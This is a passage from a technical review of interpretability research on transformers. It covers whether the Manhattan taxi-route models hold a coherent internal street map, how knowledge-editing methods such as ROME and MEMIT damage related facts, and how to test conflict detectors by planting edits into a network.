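6. **Compare the result with a null model.** Choose one that preserves the most plausible innocent cause, run the entire analysis on it, including any search or selection, and report the size of the difference along with the p-value.

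## Finding whether the stored map or its use is at fault

A conflict that remains after these checks is probably in the network itself, but it could come from either the stored features or how later layers use them. A transformer that learned to give taxi directions in Manhattan is a good case for distinguishing the two, because researchers can compare what it learned with a real street map.

### Manhattan as a list of turns

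Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, took the pickup and dropoff points of New York taxi rides and represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They turned each ride into a sequence that gave the origin, the destination, a list of moves in eight compass directions, and an end marker. They trained transformers only on these sequences, without a map.

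The taxi records don't include the routes, so Vafa and colleagues generated them as shortest paths, shortest paths under simulated traffic, and random walks of up to 100 moves. They trained a separate transformer on each kind. The random-walk model had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 91 million rides.

All three models passed the usual tests. Their top prediction was a legal move nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe read the taxi's current intersection from the last layer with 91% to 99% accuracy.

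Legal next moves are weak evidence of a map, however. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Only longer sequences of moves can show that it isn't keeping track of the board.

### Two routes to one corner

If one taxi drives north and then east, another drives east and then north, and both reach the same corner on the way to the same destination, they have the same legal continuations, because these depend only on a taxi's location and destination. The sequence compression test checks whether a model treats the two routes alike. Vafa and colleagues sample 30 complete continuations after one route, using only moves to which the model gives a probability above 0.01. They then check the same moves after the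 other route, and the pair fails if any of them does not have a probability above 0.01 there.

The sequence distinction test checks whether the model distinguishes between taxis in different situations. If a street leads east from one corner but not from another, the model should accept "east" at the first and reject it at the second. Sometimes only a sequence of several moves separates two corners. Recall is the share of the true separating sequences that the model recognizes, and precision is the share of the model's separating sequences that are correct.

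| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Perfect map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model separates different corners almost perfectly but fails the compression test half the time. The test is so strict that very few errors could produce this score. Thirty continuations of 80 moves contain 2,400 moves in total, so a model that wrongly rejected one move in 3,500 at random would fail half the pairs. With single-move continuations, the random-walk model scored 100%.

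The scores also depend on the probability threshold. At 0.0001, the random-walk model scored 0.79 for compression, 1.00 for precision and 0.97 for recall. At 0.000001, compression rose to 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11, because the model then accepted many illegal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model is incoherent at every threshold, though it comes fairly close to passing at 0.0001.

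### Streets that cannot exist

Vafa and colleagues also drew the implied map, which shows the streets that the model's routes would require. They sampled the random-walk model's routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections and kept every intersection at its true position. Their algorithm follows each route move by move and draws the real street if the move is legal. If the move is illegal, such as heading northwest where no street does, it adds a street labeled with that direction. The added street ends at the intersection within half a mile that lets the route continue for the most moves.

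The resulting map has streets labelled northwest that run east, and others that would need flyovers. Even with these additions, the algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model with a correct map that made occasional slips would produce similar results. They took legal routes and relabelled a move at random in some of them, matching the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model was not simply making transcription errors.

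This control rules out isolated errors as the explanation, but the model could still have the right map and lose track of the taxi's position on it. After a relabelled move, the rest of the route is still legal from the next real corner, so the algorithm can account for the error by adding one short street. If the model has confused two distant corners, its later moves may be legal only in the wrong neighbourhood, and the algorithm may have to draw a long street to get there.

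The algorithm also never removes a street, so one illegal move leaves a false street on the map even if the model has passed that corner legally a thousand times. The map can therefore get worse as the number of rides grows. A fairer map of the model's consistent behavior would include a street only if the model allowed the move on most visits.

Vafa and colleagues obtained more practical evidence by forcing detours. At each move, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with another legal move that still left a way to reach the destination. When they replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8%. The random-walk model's share was still 97% when they replaced half its moves this way, and 74% when they replaced three quarters. With three quarters replaced, the share fell further, to 51%, when the replacements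 were the legal moves to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". They attributed the failures on detours to incoherent world models.

### Reading positions and streets from the activations

A wrong map and a wrong position on the right map can both produce illegal moves, so the routes alone cannot show which is at fault. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, therefore examined the random-walk model's activations.

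They averaged the activations from many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average to get one direction per intersection. To read the position on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was nearest to the current activation. At layer 18 of 48, this reading was correct on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of intersections. This is not surprising, since the probe used by Vafa and colleagues had already reached 99%.

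To test whether the model uses this position, Beckmann and colleagues "teleported" the taxi. They chose two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the destination but require different moves to reach it. With the taxi at X, they subtracted 1.5 times the direction for X from the activation at layer 11 and added 1.5 times the direction for T. They counted the edit as a success if the model's next move was the one that leads from T to the destination.

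By the most generous count, teleportation worked for 99.3% of the 4,202 testable intersections. That count requires only one success in about six scenes per intersection. In a sample of 200 scenes, adding the direction of a random intersection produced the desired move 8% of the time. At that rate, six independent tries would produce at least one success for about 39% of intersections. The stricter results are more convincing. Teleportation worked in more than half the scenes for 94% of intersections, and in every scene for 66%. In the sample of 200, the correct edit worked 93% of the time, compared with 0% for no edit.

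A map must include where each street leads as well as the positions of intersections. In the street steering test, Beckmann and colleagues added an intersection's direction to a short prompt, fed the model a legal move, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. They replaced the other parts of the prompt with averages so that the result did not depend on a particular ride. The correct next intersection came first for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets they tested and was in the top five for 93.3%. With 4,516 candidates, chance cannot explain the result. Still, the correct intersection did not come first for about 2,100 streets, and for about 600 of those it was not in the top five.

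Another test used a separate linear probe for each compass direction to predict the next intersection from the activation during an ordinary ride. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections they weren't trained on. This shows that the activation contains the information needed to find the next intersection, although the probe may compute part of the answer. The steering test avoids that problem because the network itself produces the answer.

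Neither street test can detect a false street, because both check only where real streets lead. This is a serious gap, since the implied map's main defect is its extra streets. A result from Beckmann and colleagues partly fills it. They converted each intersection's average activation directly into move probabilities and recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. A false street would normally appear as an extra legal move. This method would miss a correctly labeled street that leads to the wrong place, but the street tests can catch that error.

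All these tests depend on the true map. The directions come from activations sorted by the taxi's real location, and every candidate answer is a real intersection. If the network also stored an intersection that doesn't exist, the analysis would have no direction for it. So the tests show that the network contains much of the real map, but not that it contains nothing else.

### Finding the position and heading for the destination

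The model keeps a running estimate of position instead of recomputing it from the whole list of moves. When Beckmann and colleagues erased position information from earlier points in rides of 27 to 34 moves, the accuracy of their reading fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping position information at only the last six points restored accuracy to 91.7%. Erasing the same number of random dimensions had no effect.

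A separate part of the activation, which they call the goal compass, gives the bearing from the taxi to its destination. They grouped activations by this bearing and found a plane in which an activation's angle predicts the bearing with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi roughly followed it over the next 12 moves. When they removed the compass, over 99% of moves remained legal, but the share of 18- to 32-move trips that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%.

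A route can therefore fail even when the map and the position are both correct. In such cases, an analyst who took every missed destination as evidence of a bad map would blame the wrong part of the network.

### How a wrong position produces an illegal move

Beckmann and colleagues ran what they called the stress test, using the same kind of rides from which Vafa and colleagues had drawn the implied map. The taxi reached its destination on 81% of these rides and made an illegal move on 8.5%. Vafa and colleagues had counted about 20% of such rides as invalid, so roughly half of those invalid rides probably contained no illegal move but failed to end at the destination.

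The origin and destination are typically 32 moves apart in stress rides, compared with 9 in training rides, which are random walks and often loop back towards their start. Points at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from its end make up 5.4% of points in stress rides, compared with 0.1% in rides like those used for training. These points account for 57% of the illegal moves.

At such points, the signal for the true intersection weakens. The model stores its intersection directions in superposition, with 90% of their variation in only 244 dimensions, so they overlap. Signals for wrong intersections also get stronger as a ride goes on. If the true signal is weak enough, a wrong intersection can give the highest reading, and the model then favours moves that are legal there. Beckmann and colleagues reproduced the fault. When they weakened the true signal and added noise to activations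 that had shown the correct position, the model began to make illegal moves.

Most confusions do no immediate harm, because the network gives similar directions to intersections with the same legal moves. If two intersections both allow only north and east, confusing them cannot make the next move illegal. Harmless confusions typically involve directions with a cosine of 0.65 and intersections that share all their legal moves. When a confusion leads to an illegal move but the directions still overlap, the cosine is typically 0.38 and the intersections share only a third of their legal moves. On stress rides, a wrong intersection gave the highest reading on 1.5% of moves, and the reading was right again within five moves in 68% of those cases.

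Beckmann and colleagues call this arrangement affordance packing, where an affordance is a move that a corner allows. They report that 91% of intersection directions are closest to the average direction for intersections with the same legal moves. However, each average includes the direction being compared, which inflates the figure when few intersections share the same moves. By a fairer measure, 61% of intersections have exactly the same legal moves as the intersection with the most similar direction, compared with less than 10% expected by chance.

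The grouping fits the pattern of harmless errors, but the evidence that it prevents illegal moves is indirect. A direct test would rearrange the directions so that overlapping ones no longer shared legal moves, keep the total overlap the same, and count the errors.

The detour failures follow the same pattern. When three quarters of moves were replaced by the legal move the model rated least likely, 25.6% of rides contained an illegal move. A single forced move did not noticeably weaken the position signal, but repeated forced moves did, because they kept the taxi far from its destination late in the ride, on routes the model rated very unlikely.

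### What the repairs show

Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by correcting the activation just before an illegal move. In one repair, they kept only the signal for the true intersection in the position dimensions. The table shows the share of illegal-move probability that this repair removed in the stress test.

| Fault in the position signal | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed |
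|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection with an overlapping direction reads highest | 25% | 80% |
| The true intersection reads highest, but wrong ones still promote illegal moves | 24% | 90% |
| A wrong intersection with little overlap reads highest | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to stop is active and noise is unusually high | 16% | 74% |

Most of the remaining illegal moves were sampled by chance, although the model had given them almost no probability. Strengthening the true signal also helped, removing 75% of the illegal probability in the third type of fault.

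They also added the true intersection's direction after every move, then reran the original tests.

| Test | Before | With the true position added |
|---|---|---|
| Stress rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that end at the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

This repair prevented about two thirds of the illegal stress rides, but only a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the compression failures. Some of the remaining failures may come from the compass or from stopping in the wrong place, which a better position signal would not fix. The results suggest that errors in locating the taxi are the main cause of illegal moves on stress rides and one of several causes of failure in the other tests.

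The analyst has to know the taxi's true position to make either repair, so both repairs also supply information that the network was failing to recover. Each intersection's direction makes the legal moves there more likely. A network that stored only a list of legal moves for each intersection, with no record of where the streets lead, could therefore respond to the repairs in the same way. The repairs show that the stored legal moves are mostly right, but the claim that the network stores a connected map depends on the steering and probing tests.

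Another experiment is more informative about false streets and doesn't require editing the activations. Beckmann and colleagues took 60 pairs of 12-move routes, each pair ending at the same intersection, and changed only the destination. When the destination was one to four moves away, the continuations contained 0.06 illegal moves per thousand and the compression score was 0.983. When it was 61 to 99 moves away, the rate was 9.18 per thousand and the score was 0.167. The model's activations gave the correct shared intersection at the start in 99.8% of cases.

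If the network had stored a false street at a corner, it should make the illegal move along that street whatever the taxi's destination. The error rate instead rises about 150-fold with distance, which suggests that most errors come from difficult rides. The comparison isn't perfect, because routes to distant destinations pass through other parts of the city. An analyst could settle this by checking whether illegal moves made late in a ride recur when the taxi visits the same corners early in a ride.

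### What remains in dispute

Beckmann and colleagues call the internal map "highly faithful". Their results justify this for positions and legal moves, but it is too strong for street connections, because the right intersection did not rank first in the steering test for almost a quarter of streets. Some of those misses may come from the artificial prompt, which gives the model one previous position when it normally uses many.

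Another problem with the steering test is that, in a smaller model, its top-five score fell from 59% to 32% over the later part of training, while the probe's accuracy rose from 72% to 83%. Beckmann and colleagues therefore treat success in the steering test as sufficient but not necessary evidence of stored streets. That is reasonable if the prompt is at fault, but it leaves them relying on the probe in the models where the two tests disagree.

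The two groups also use different standards. Vafa and colleagues say that a model recovers a map if it generates all legal sequences and no illegal ones. The random-walk model fails this standard whatever its activations contain, but the reanalysis undermines the inference from an impossible implied map to an incoherent internal one, at least for this model. Someone who uses the model for directions will still receive some illegal routes, so the warning about its fragility stands. Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply by early October 2026.

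The reanalysis gives less reason to revise the verdict on the other two transformers. In the shortest-path model, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections, and their street probe was right 23.5% of the time. For the model trained with simulated traffic, the figures were 17.1% and 12.2%. These models may really have poor maps, but the method causes part of the difficulty. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, a trained probe read positions with 92% accuracy, compared with 54% for the averaged directions.

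Both groups found that training on random routes produces better models. Vafa and colleagues saw the same contrast in the board game Othello, where a model trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and one trained on championship games scored 0. Vafa suggests in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* that random players reveal the full set of possible moves, including bad ones that champions would avoid.

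### Training the network to predict its own next state

A network may also find it easier to keep track of position if its training rewards a consistent way of updating it. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that ordinary training gives a transformer little reason to summarize a route as a position, because attention can look up any earlier move again. Their method adds a small network that predicts the transformer's next final-layer activation from its current one and the next move. The training loss is

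L = L_token + λ₁L_state + λ₂L_output.

L_token is the usual error in predicting the next token. L_state measures how far the predicted activation is from the actual one, and L_output measures how much the next-token probabilities from the two activations differ. The λs set the weight of each added term. After training, the transformer works without the small network.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next-token predictions and the activation updates are both exact, each activation contains everything in the past route that matters for predicting the rest. The theorem allows the activation to contain other information too. For example, an activation that stored the complete list of moves would meet both conditions, since adding the next move to the list gives the next activation. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the method produces a compact summary of position.

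The models were trained on the random-walk data for six passes instead of one and tested on destinations up to 50 moves away. The map implied by the model with the new objective had sparse, mostly local false streets. Its activations also varied along fewer dimensions, effectively 53 compared with 160 for ordinary training.

Much of the improvement over the original map probably comes from the longer training and easier test. An ordinary next-token model trained and tested in the same way scored 0.65 for compression, compared with 0.50 in the study by Vafa and colleagues. Beckmann and colleagues later ran both newer models on the original, harder tests.

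| Measure | Ordinary training | With next-state prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Compression, destinations up to 50 moves away | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Valid routes with 75% random detours, same destinations | 85% | 95% |
| Compression, original test | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| Success with 75% adversarial detours, original test | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Stress rides without an illegal move | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Streets read correctly by the probe | 81.9% | 94.8% |
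| Moves at which a wrong intersection reads highest | 0.56% | 0.24% |

The new objective seems to improve how the network represents streets and tracks position, but this barely affects its success on the original tests. The steering test suggests the opposite about streets, since the top-five score was 40% for the ordinary model and 17% for the model with next-state prediction. A cleaner implied map could result from better stored streets, more reliable tracking or easier rides, so the map alone doesn't show which of these caused it.

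### Decode, intervene, repair, retest

The taxi studies suggest a procedure for any network whose answers contradict each other.

| Step | What the analyst does | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Decode | Reads the items and their relations from the activations on easy cases | A contradiction already present here suggests faulty storage |
| Intervene | Changes one stored item and checks whether the answer changes as predicted | No more effect than a random edit means there is no evidence that the network uses the decoded structure |
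| Repair | Restores the weak or missing signal in cases that fail | Fewer failures suggest faulty use, and errors that persist at the same items suggest faulty storage |
| Retest | Runs the original test again on new cases | The failures that remain need another explanation |

The decoding step should also test for relations that are not supposed to exist. In the taxi case, the analyst would feed the model illegal moves as well as legal ones and check whether the activation along any intersection's direction increases. Testing only legal moves can reveal missing streets but not false ones.

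Choosing the layer and strength that give the best results can also inflate an edit's measured success. Beckmann and colleagues chose both using 200 scenes, then reported results for all 24,877, so the selection could have had little effect on the totals. The control edit should be the same size and affect the same part of the activation, because a large change anywhere can disrupt the output.

A repair is most informative if it does not give the model the answers it is tested on. For example, one could train the random-walk model further on long rides confined to one part of Manhattan. If the model has trouble tracking position late in a ride, illegal moves should become rarer across the whole city, but if it has stored the streets wrongly, the improvement should be mainly in the area covered by the new rides.

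The procedure also needs testing on a network whose fault is known. Researchers can create one by editing a stored fact, then check whether the procedure finds the change.

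## Planting a contradiction to see what it breaks

A researcher who rewrites one fact stored in a network knows which relation now conflicts with the rest, and can compare the network's other answers before and after the change. In the taxi studies, researchers didn't know beforehand whether the network had stored a false street, so they had no such baseline for comparison.

### Rewriting a stored fact

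Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one question, ideally without changing its answers to any others. People usually use it to correct mistaken or outdated facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME.

ROME treats a weight matrix W in an early or middle layer as a memory that turns keys into values. Suppose an editor wants a model to answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The key k is the average input to the matrix when the model reads "Eiffel Tower" in many contexts. ROME searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Rome" when v replaces the matrix's usual output. It then adds to W the matrix

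Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

where C is the average of qqᵀ over many sample keys q. Multiplying Δ by k gives v − Wk, so the edited matrix turns k into v. The edit also changes the output for any other key q, by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

This change is zero only if kᵀC⁻¹q is zero, meaning q and k do not overlap in this weighted sense. Superposition makes such overlaps common. The edit shifts the values of all overlapping facts along the same line, and the shift is larger when the new value is further from the old one.

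### Five people around a table

Suppose Alice, Bob, Carol, Dan and Eve sit around a table in that order, going clockwise. A network stores who sits one place clockwise, one place anticlockwise and two places clockwise from each person, which makes 15 facts. A researcher edits one of these facts so that the network stores Carol, instead of Bob, as the person one place clockwise from Alice.

| Question | Answer still stored | Answer that follows from the new link |
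|---|---|---|
| Who is one place anticlockwise from Carol? | Bob | Alice |
| Who is one place anticlockwise from Bob? | Alice | Nobody |
| Who is two places clockwise from Alice? | Carol | Dan |
| Who is two places clockwise from Eve? | Bob | Carol |

Alice and Bob now have the same clockwise neighbour, and a clockwise walk from Alice returns to her after four steps without passing Bob. The anticlockwise facts don't change because ROME edits a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and its reverse need separate edits.

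The new link doesn't determine how to resolve the conflict, because six seatings put Carol directly clockwise from Alice. Even the three closest to the old order change three of the five clockwise links. The researcher has to choose a seating before marking the network's other answers right or wrong. Facts about the world raise the same difficulty. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) give the example of an edit that replaces Michael Jordan with Reggie Miller as the most valuable basketball player of 1998. It is unclear whether the model should then place Miller on Jordan's team.

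### Three rings in a small transformer

Nishi and colleagues built a much larger version of the seating problem. They arranged 2,048 entities in three rings, each in its own random order. Each ring has eight relations, which give the entity one to four places away in either direction. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts, leaving out some reverse facts to see whether the model could infer them.

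Before any edit, the model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the ring, and inferred the missing reverse facts about equally well. It also got 79% to 94% of unseen two-relation combinations right. When Nishi and colleagues projected its activations into a few dimensions, the entities formed a ring in the correct order.

They then edited single facts. A corrective edit fixed a fact that the model had got wrong, and a counterfactual edit replaced a correct answer with one that was one to four places away. To measure the effect on the representation, they computed the distances between all pairs of entities before the edit (D₀) and after it (D₁), and calculated

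R = ‖D₁ − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖.

"Representation Shattering in Transformers" hypothesizes that editing damages a model by distorting the shape in which it arranges related entities, and that this distortion, called representation shattering, grows with the distance between the old and new facts. The paper tests ROME and three later methods, including PMET and MEMIT, which can spread many edits over several layers.

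| Distance between old and new answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion R in the edited ring, ROME | 1.80 | 21.93 | 26.22 | 27.90 |
| Distortion R in the edited ring, MEMIT | 1.89 | 8.58 | 9.32 | 8.78 |
| Distortion R in the edited ring, PMET | 1.83 | 6.55 | 6.44 | 6.41 |
| Points of recall lost in the edited ring, ROME | 1.5 | 67.0 | 77.1 | 77.9 |
| Points of recall lost in an unrelated ring, ROME | 1.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
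| Points of recall lost in an unrelated ring, MEMIT | 1.2 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| Points of recall lost in an unrelated ring, PMET | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 52.7 |

The distortion values are presumably percentages, since a plain ratio of 1.80 would mean an almost harmless edit changed the distances by nearly twice their original size.

Nearly all the growth in distortion occurs between distances of one and two. After that, it rises slowly for ROME, rises and then falls for MEMIT, and stays flat for PMET. This pattern fits a threshold better than steady growth with distance.

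Distortion also explains only part of the loss of accuracy. Among corrective ROME edits, the two were closely related (r² = 0.905). But at a distance of four, MEMIT reduces recall nearly as much as ROME does, with less than a third of the distortion. This mismatch may arise partly because R counts uniform stretching of the whole ring as distortion, even though the shape stays the same. Dividing each set of distances by its own average would correct for that.

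### Damage without a contradiction

The planted contradiction itself seems to cause little of the damage. The three rings have independent orders, so a false link in one doesn't contradict anything in the others, yet ROME damaged the unrelated rings as badly as the edited one.

The damage is also much larger than consistency requires. Moving one entity to another place in its ring can make any single new fact true, and it changes at most 48 of the ring's 16,384 facts. A model could therefore adopt the new fact and stay consistent while losing at most 0.3% of its old answers, whereas ROME lowered accuracy by 67 to 78 percentage points at distances of two or more.

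Corrective edits give the clearest comparison because they remove a contradiction. With ROME, they lowered recall by about 22 points in all three rings, while inserting a false answer one place from the correct one lowered it by less than 2. The size of the required change could explain both results, since the wrong answer being corrected may be far from the right one. The ROME formula predicts that an edit's effect on other facts grows with the difference between the old and new values.

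The transformer's small size probably exaggerates the effect. Its embeddings have 24 dimensions for 2,048 entities, so their representations must overlap heavily. Nishi and colleagues attribute the fragility to transformers storing facts in a compressed, entangled way. They also argue that varying the edit distance comes close to intervening on the representation, which would make the distortion a cause of the lost accuracy, though they don't claim proof. But a larger weight change could independently cause both the distortion and the lost accuracy. Adding random rank-one matrices of the same size as the real edits would show how much damage any such change does.

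### Months and cities in pretrained models

Llama 3 8B Instruct arranges the months of the year in a ring at layer 19. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to change the model's answers about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after each month. Each set of 36 edits made the answers one, two or three months too early. As this error grew, the ring became more distorted and the model's accuracy on a general reasoning benchmark gradually declined.

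These edits are a less controlled test than the single edits in the small transformer. They agree with one another, since each set treats "eight months later" as the same shorter interval throughout the year, and they conflict only with what the model has learned elsewhere about the calendar. The decline also results from all 36 changes together, so it doesn't show the effect of a single contradiction.

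The distortion also grew with distance in Mamba 2.8B, a language model with a different architecture. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) had already shown how to apply ROME to Mamba's weight matrices. Nishi and colleagues didn't measure Mamba's reasoning because the version they used wasn't trained to follow instructions.

They also edited GPT-2 XL to place 25 European cities in false countries. Moving a city to the country furthest from it in the model's representation caused about 15% more distortion, on average, than moving it to the nearest. Even an edit that moved only the city itself would produce some of this difference, because moving a city further changes its distances to the other cities more. But when they moved Paris, the representations of the other cities and countries also collapsed inward.

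### Related facts that stay behind

An edit can also fail by changing too little, as when the network in the seating example still answers that Bob sits anticlockwise from Carol. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark to test for an edit's "ripple effects", the other updates it implies. They found that leading methods often failed to update related facts consistently.

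*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines edits that conflict with each other and edits that distort what a model has stored about a subject. It suggests using logical rules to catch conflicts. *OneEdit* (2024) describes a system that checks each proposed fact against a separate database. The system looks for an existing fact with the same subject and relation but a different answer, and for conflicts with the reversed statement. Earlier work cited in *OneEdit* found that repeated edits to one fact can leave several conflicting versions in the weights. But the database records only what the editor intended, so checking it can't reveal a conflict that the edit creates by accident inside the network.

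Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the side effects of model editing in *Editing the Mind of Giants* and found that researchers were using inconsistent measures and benchmarks. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposed that unwanted ripple effects come mainly from correlations between facts in a model's internal representation, which is consistent with the role of overlapping keys in ROME.

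Newer methods have reduced the damage without eliminating it. In the three-ring transformer, a corrective edit lowered recall in an unrelated ring by 22 points with ROME, 7 with MEMIT, 4 with AlphaEdit and 2 with PMET, but all four methods still did severe damage when the new answer was two or more places away. Ripple effects were still an open problem when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) returned to them. It cites recent work on predicting ripple effects from entangled representations and on spreading an edit along chains of logical rules. Nishi and colleagues suggest moving away from targeted weight edits, for example by having the model look facts up or by training it further on documents that state the new fact.

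### One regularity stored in pieces

An edit can easily leave related facts unchanged if the network stores one regularity in several places. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary training tends to produce this arrangement. They call the result a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured when separate mechanisms handle cases that one mechanism could cover, and entangled when changing one behaviour also changes others that should be independent. We would expect fracture to cause ripple failures, while damage to unrelated facts looks more like a result of entanglement.

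A fractured representation need not contain any contradiction. For example, the function

y = a × relu(x) + b × relu(−x)

equals |x| when a and b are both 1. It stores the slope twice, once for each side. Changing a to 2 makes the two sides disagree, whereas a network that multiplied both terms by one shared weight would stay symmetric. The two networks give identical outputs until someone changes a weight, so no test of their answers could tell them apart beforehand.

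Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so one image shows the network's complete behaviour. The activity of each internal unit can also be drawn as an image. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues rebuilt it as an ordinary layered network, then gave a copy random initial weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the image.

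The two networks' outputs looked the same, but their internal images differed. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network showed no such symmetry until the output layer. Changing single weights in the bred network opened the mouth or closed an eye, while similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

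This is good evidence that networks with identical outputs can have very different internal organization. It is much weaker evidence about language models, and Kumar and colleagues discuss several reasons for caution.

- **The choice of axes.** Features might look disordered only because the analyst examines single units instead of directions that combine them. Kumar and colleagues also changed the weights along random directions, and the trained network still produced distorted pictures.
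- **The amount of data.** A network that sees one skull has little reason to learn that skulls are symmetric. One trained on many skulls might combine the two halves. Kumar and colleagues reply that data will always be scarce on the newest subjects, where a unified representation would be most useful.
- **The architecture.** Transformers reuse the same weights at every position in a text, which could reduce fracture, though other features of large models could increase it.

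Kumar and colleagues' examples from language models are only suggestive. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. GPT-3 may have had separate mechanisms for the two sums, but a single unreliable mechanism that was sensitive to wording could also explain its results. Kumar and colleagues also cite the fragile taxi models, although a later study of the models' activations traced many of the illegal moves to the models losing track of their position.

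Two further papers, both with authors from the original team, develop the idea. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) show that gradient descent does not inevitably produce fracture. They trained a second network to compress the main network's activations, and penalized the main network for activations that were hard to compress. This gave a more regular internal picture of a butterfly, and helped a transformer learning division modulo 97 generalize in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps.

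Lehman and Stanley (*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2026) repeatedly trained networks towards a new pattern and back on only part of their input, then measured the damage to the rest. Networks with unified representations lost much less. They could still break if the new pattern was too far from the old one, much as the larger edits did the most damage in the ring experiments. The unified networks were either handmade or from Picbreeder, so the advantage has yet to be shown for a large model that learned its representation from data.

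### Conflicts that training produces

A network with a planted contradiction can keep working. After a ROME edit that moved an answer one place, the three-ring model lost only about 2 points of recall, so one inconsistent relation does not necessarily spread and ruin everything the network has stored.

The severe cases are less informative about conflicts that arise in training, because an edit changes the weights suddenly and the rest of the network has no chance to adjust. When a conflict develops during training, the other weights change along with it, and training tends to remove the conflict if it causes frequent errors. The conflicts that survive are probably those that rarely matter on the training data, or that the network needs, as in the XOR circuit. They could still cause errors on unusual inputs, but the editing experiments don't measure this.

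A better comparison would put the contradiction in the training data. A researcher could train one network on a consistent ring and another on the same ring with a single false link, using the same initial weights. If the second network lost accuracy only near the false link, the contradiction would be mostly harmless. The comparison would also show whether the second network distorts the ring to fit the false link or stores the link as an exception.

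### Testing a detector on a planted conflict

Researchers can also use planted conflicts to estimate how often a detection method misses a real one. They make many copies of a network, plant a conflict at a random place in each, and count how many the method finds. If it misses all of ten planted conflicts, its true detection rate is probably below 26%, because at any higher rate ten misses in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

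The planted conflict has to be one that the method could detect. For example, planted cycles cannot test a linear probe for rank, because the probe gives each item a single number and so can never show a cycle. The edit also has to leave the rest of the network intact. ROME edits of two or more places destroyed most of the three-ring model's facts, so the researcher would no longer know which relations conflicted. Edits of one place are more suitable, provided the model gives the new answer and still gives the old answers to related questions.

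The test also needs sham edits, which change the weights by the same amount without creating a contradiction. They provide a baseline for the effects of disturbance alone, which some models tolerated less well than others in the steering experiments. One kind of sham would move an entity in the ring and update every fact that depends on its position. If a method flags 40 of 50 planted conflicts and 35 of 50 shams, it is mostly detecting the edit itself.

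The synthetic datasets of Parisini and colleagues amount to a version of this test, with the consistent links serving as sham controls. Their score did not separate contradictory links from consistent ones well. Grant and Wang's check used artificial data without a twist, so it tested only for false alarms. The distortion measure R can't be used as a detector in the same way, because it requires a copy of the network from before the edit.

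A method could also pass by detecting the editing tool instead of the contradiction. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) identifies the edited layer from the trace that a ROME edit leaves. ROME adds a multiple of the same vector to every row of the matrix (a rank-one change), whether or not the new fact contradicts others. Sham edits made with ROME would expose a method that relied on this trace. Conflicts planted through training data would too, because they don't leave a rank-one change.
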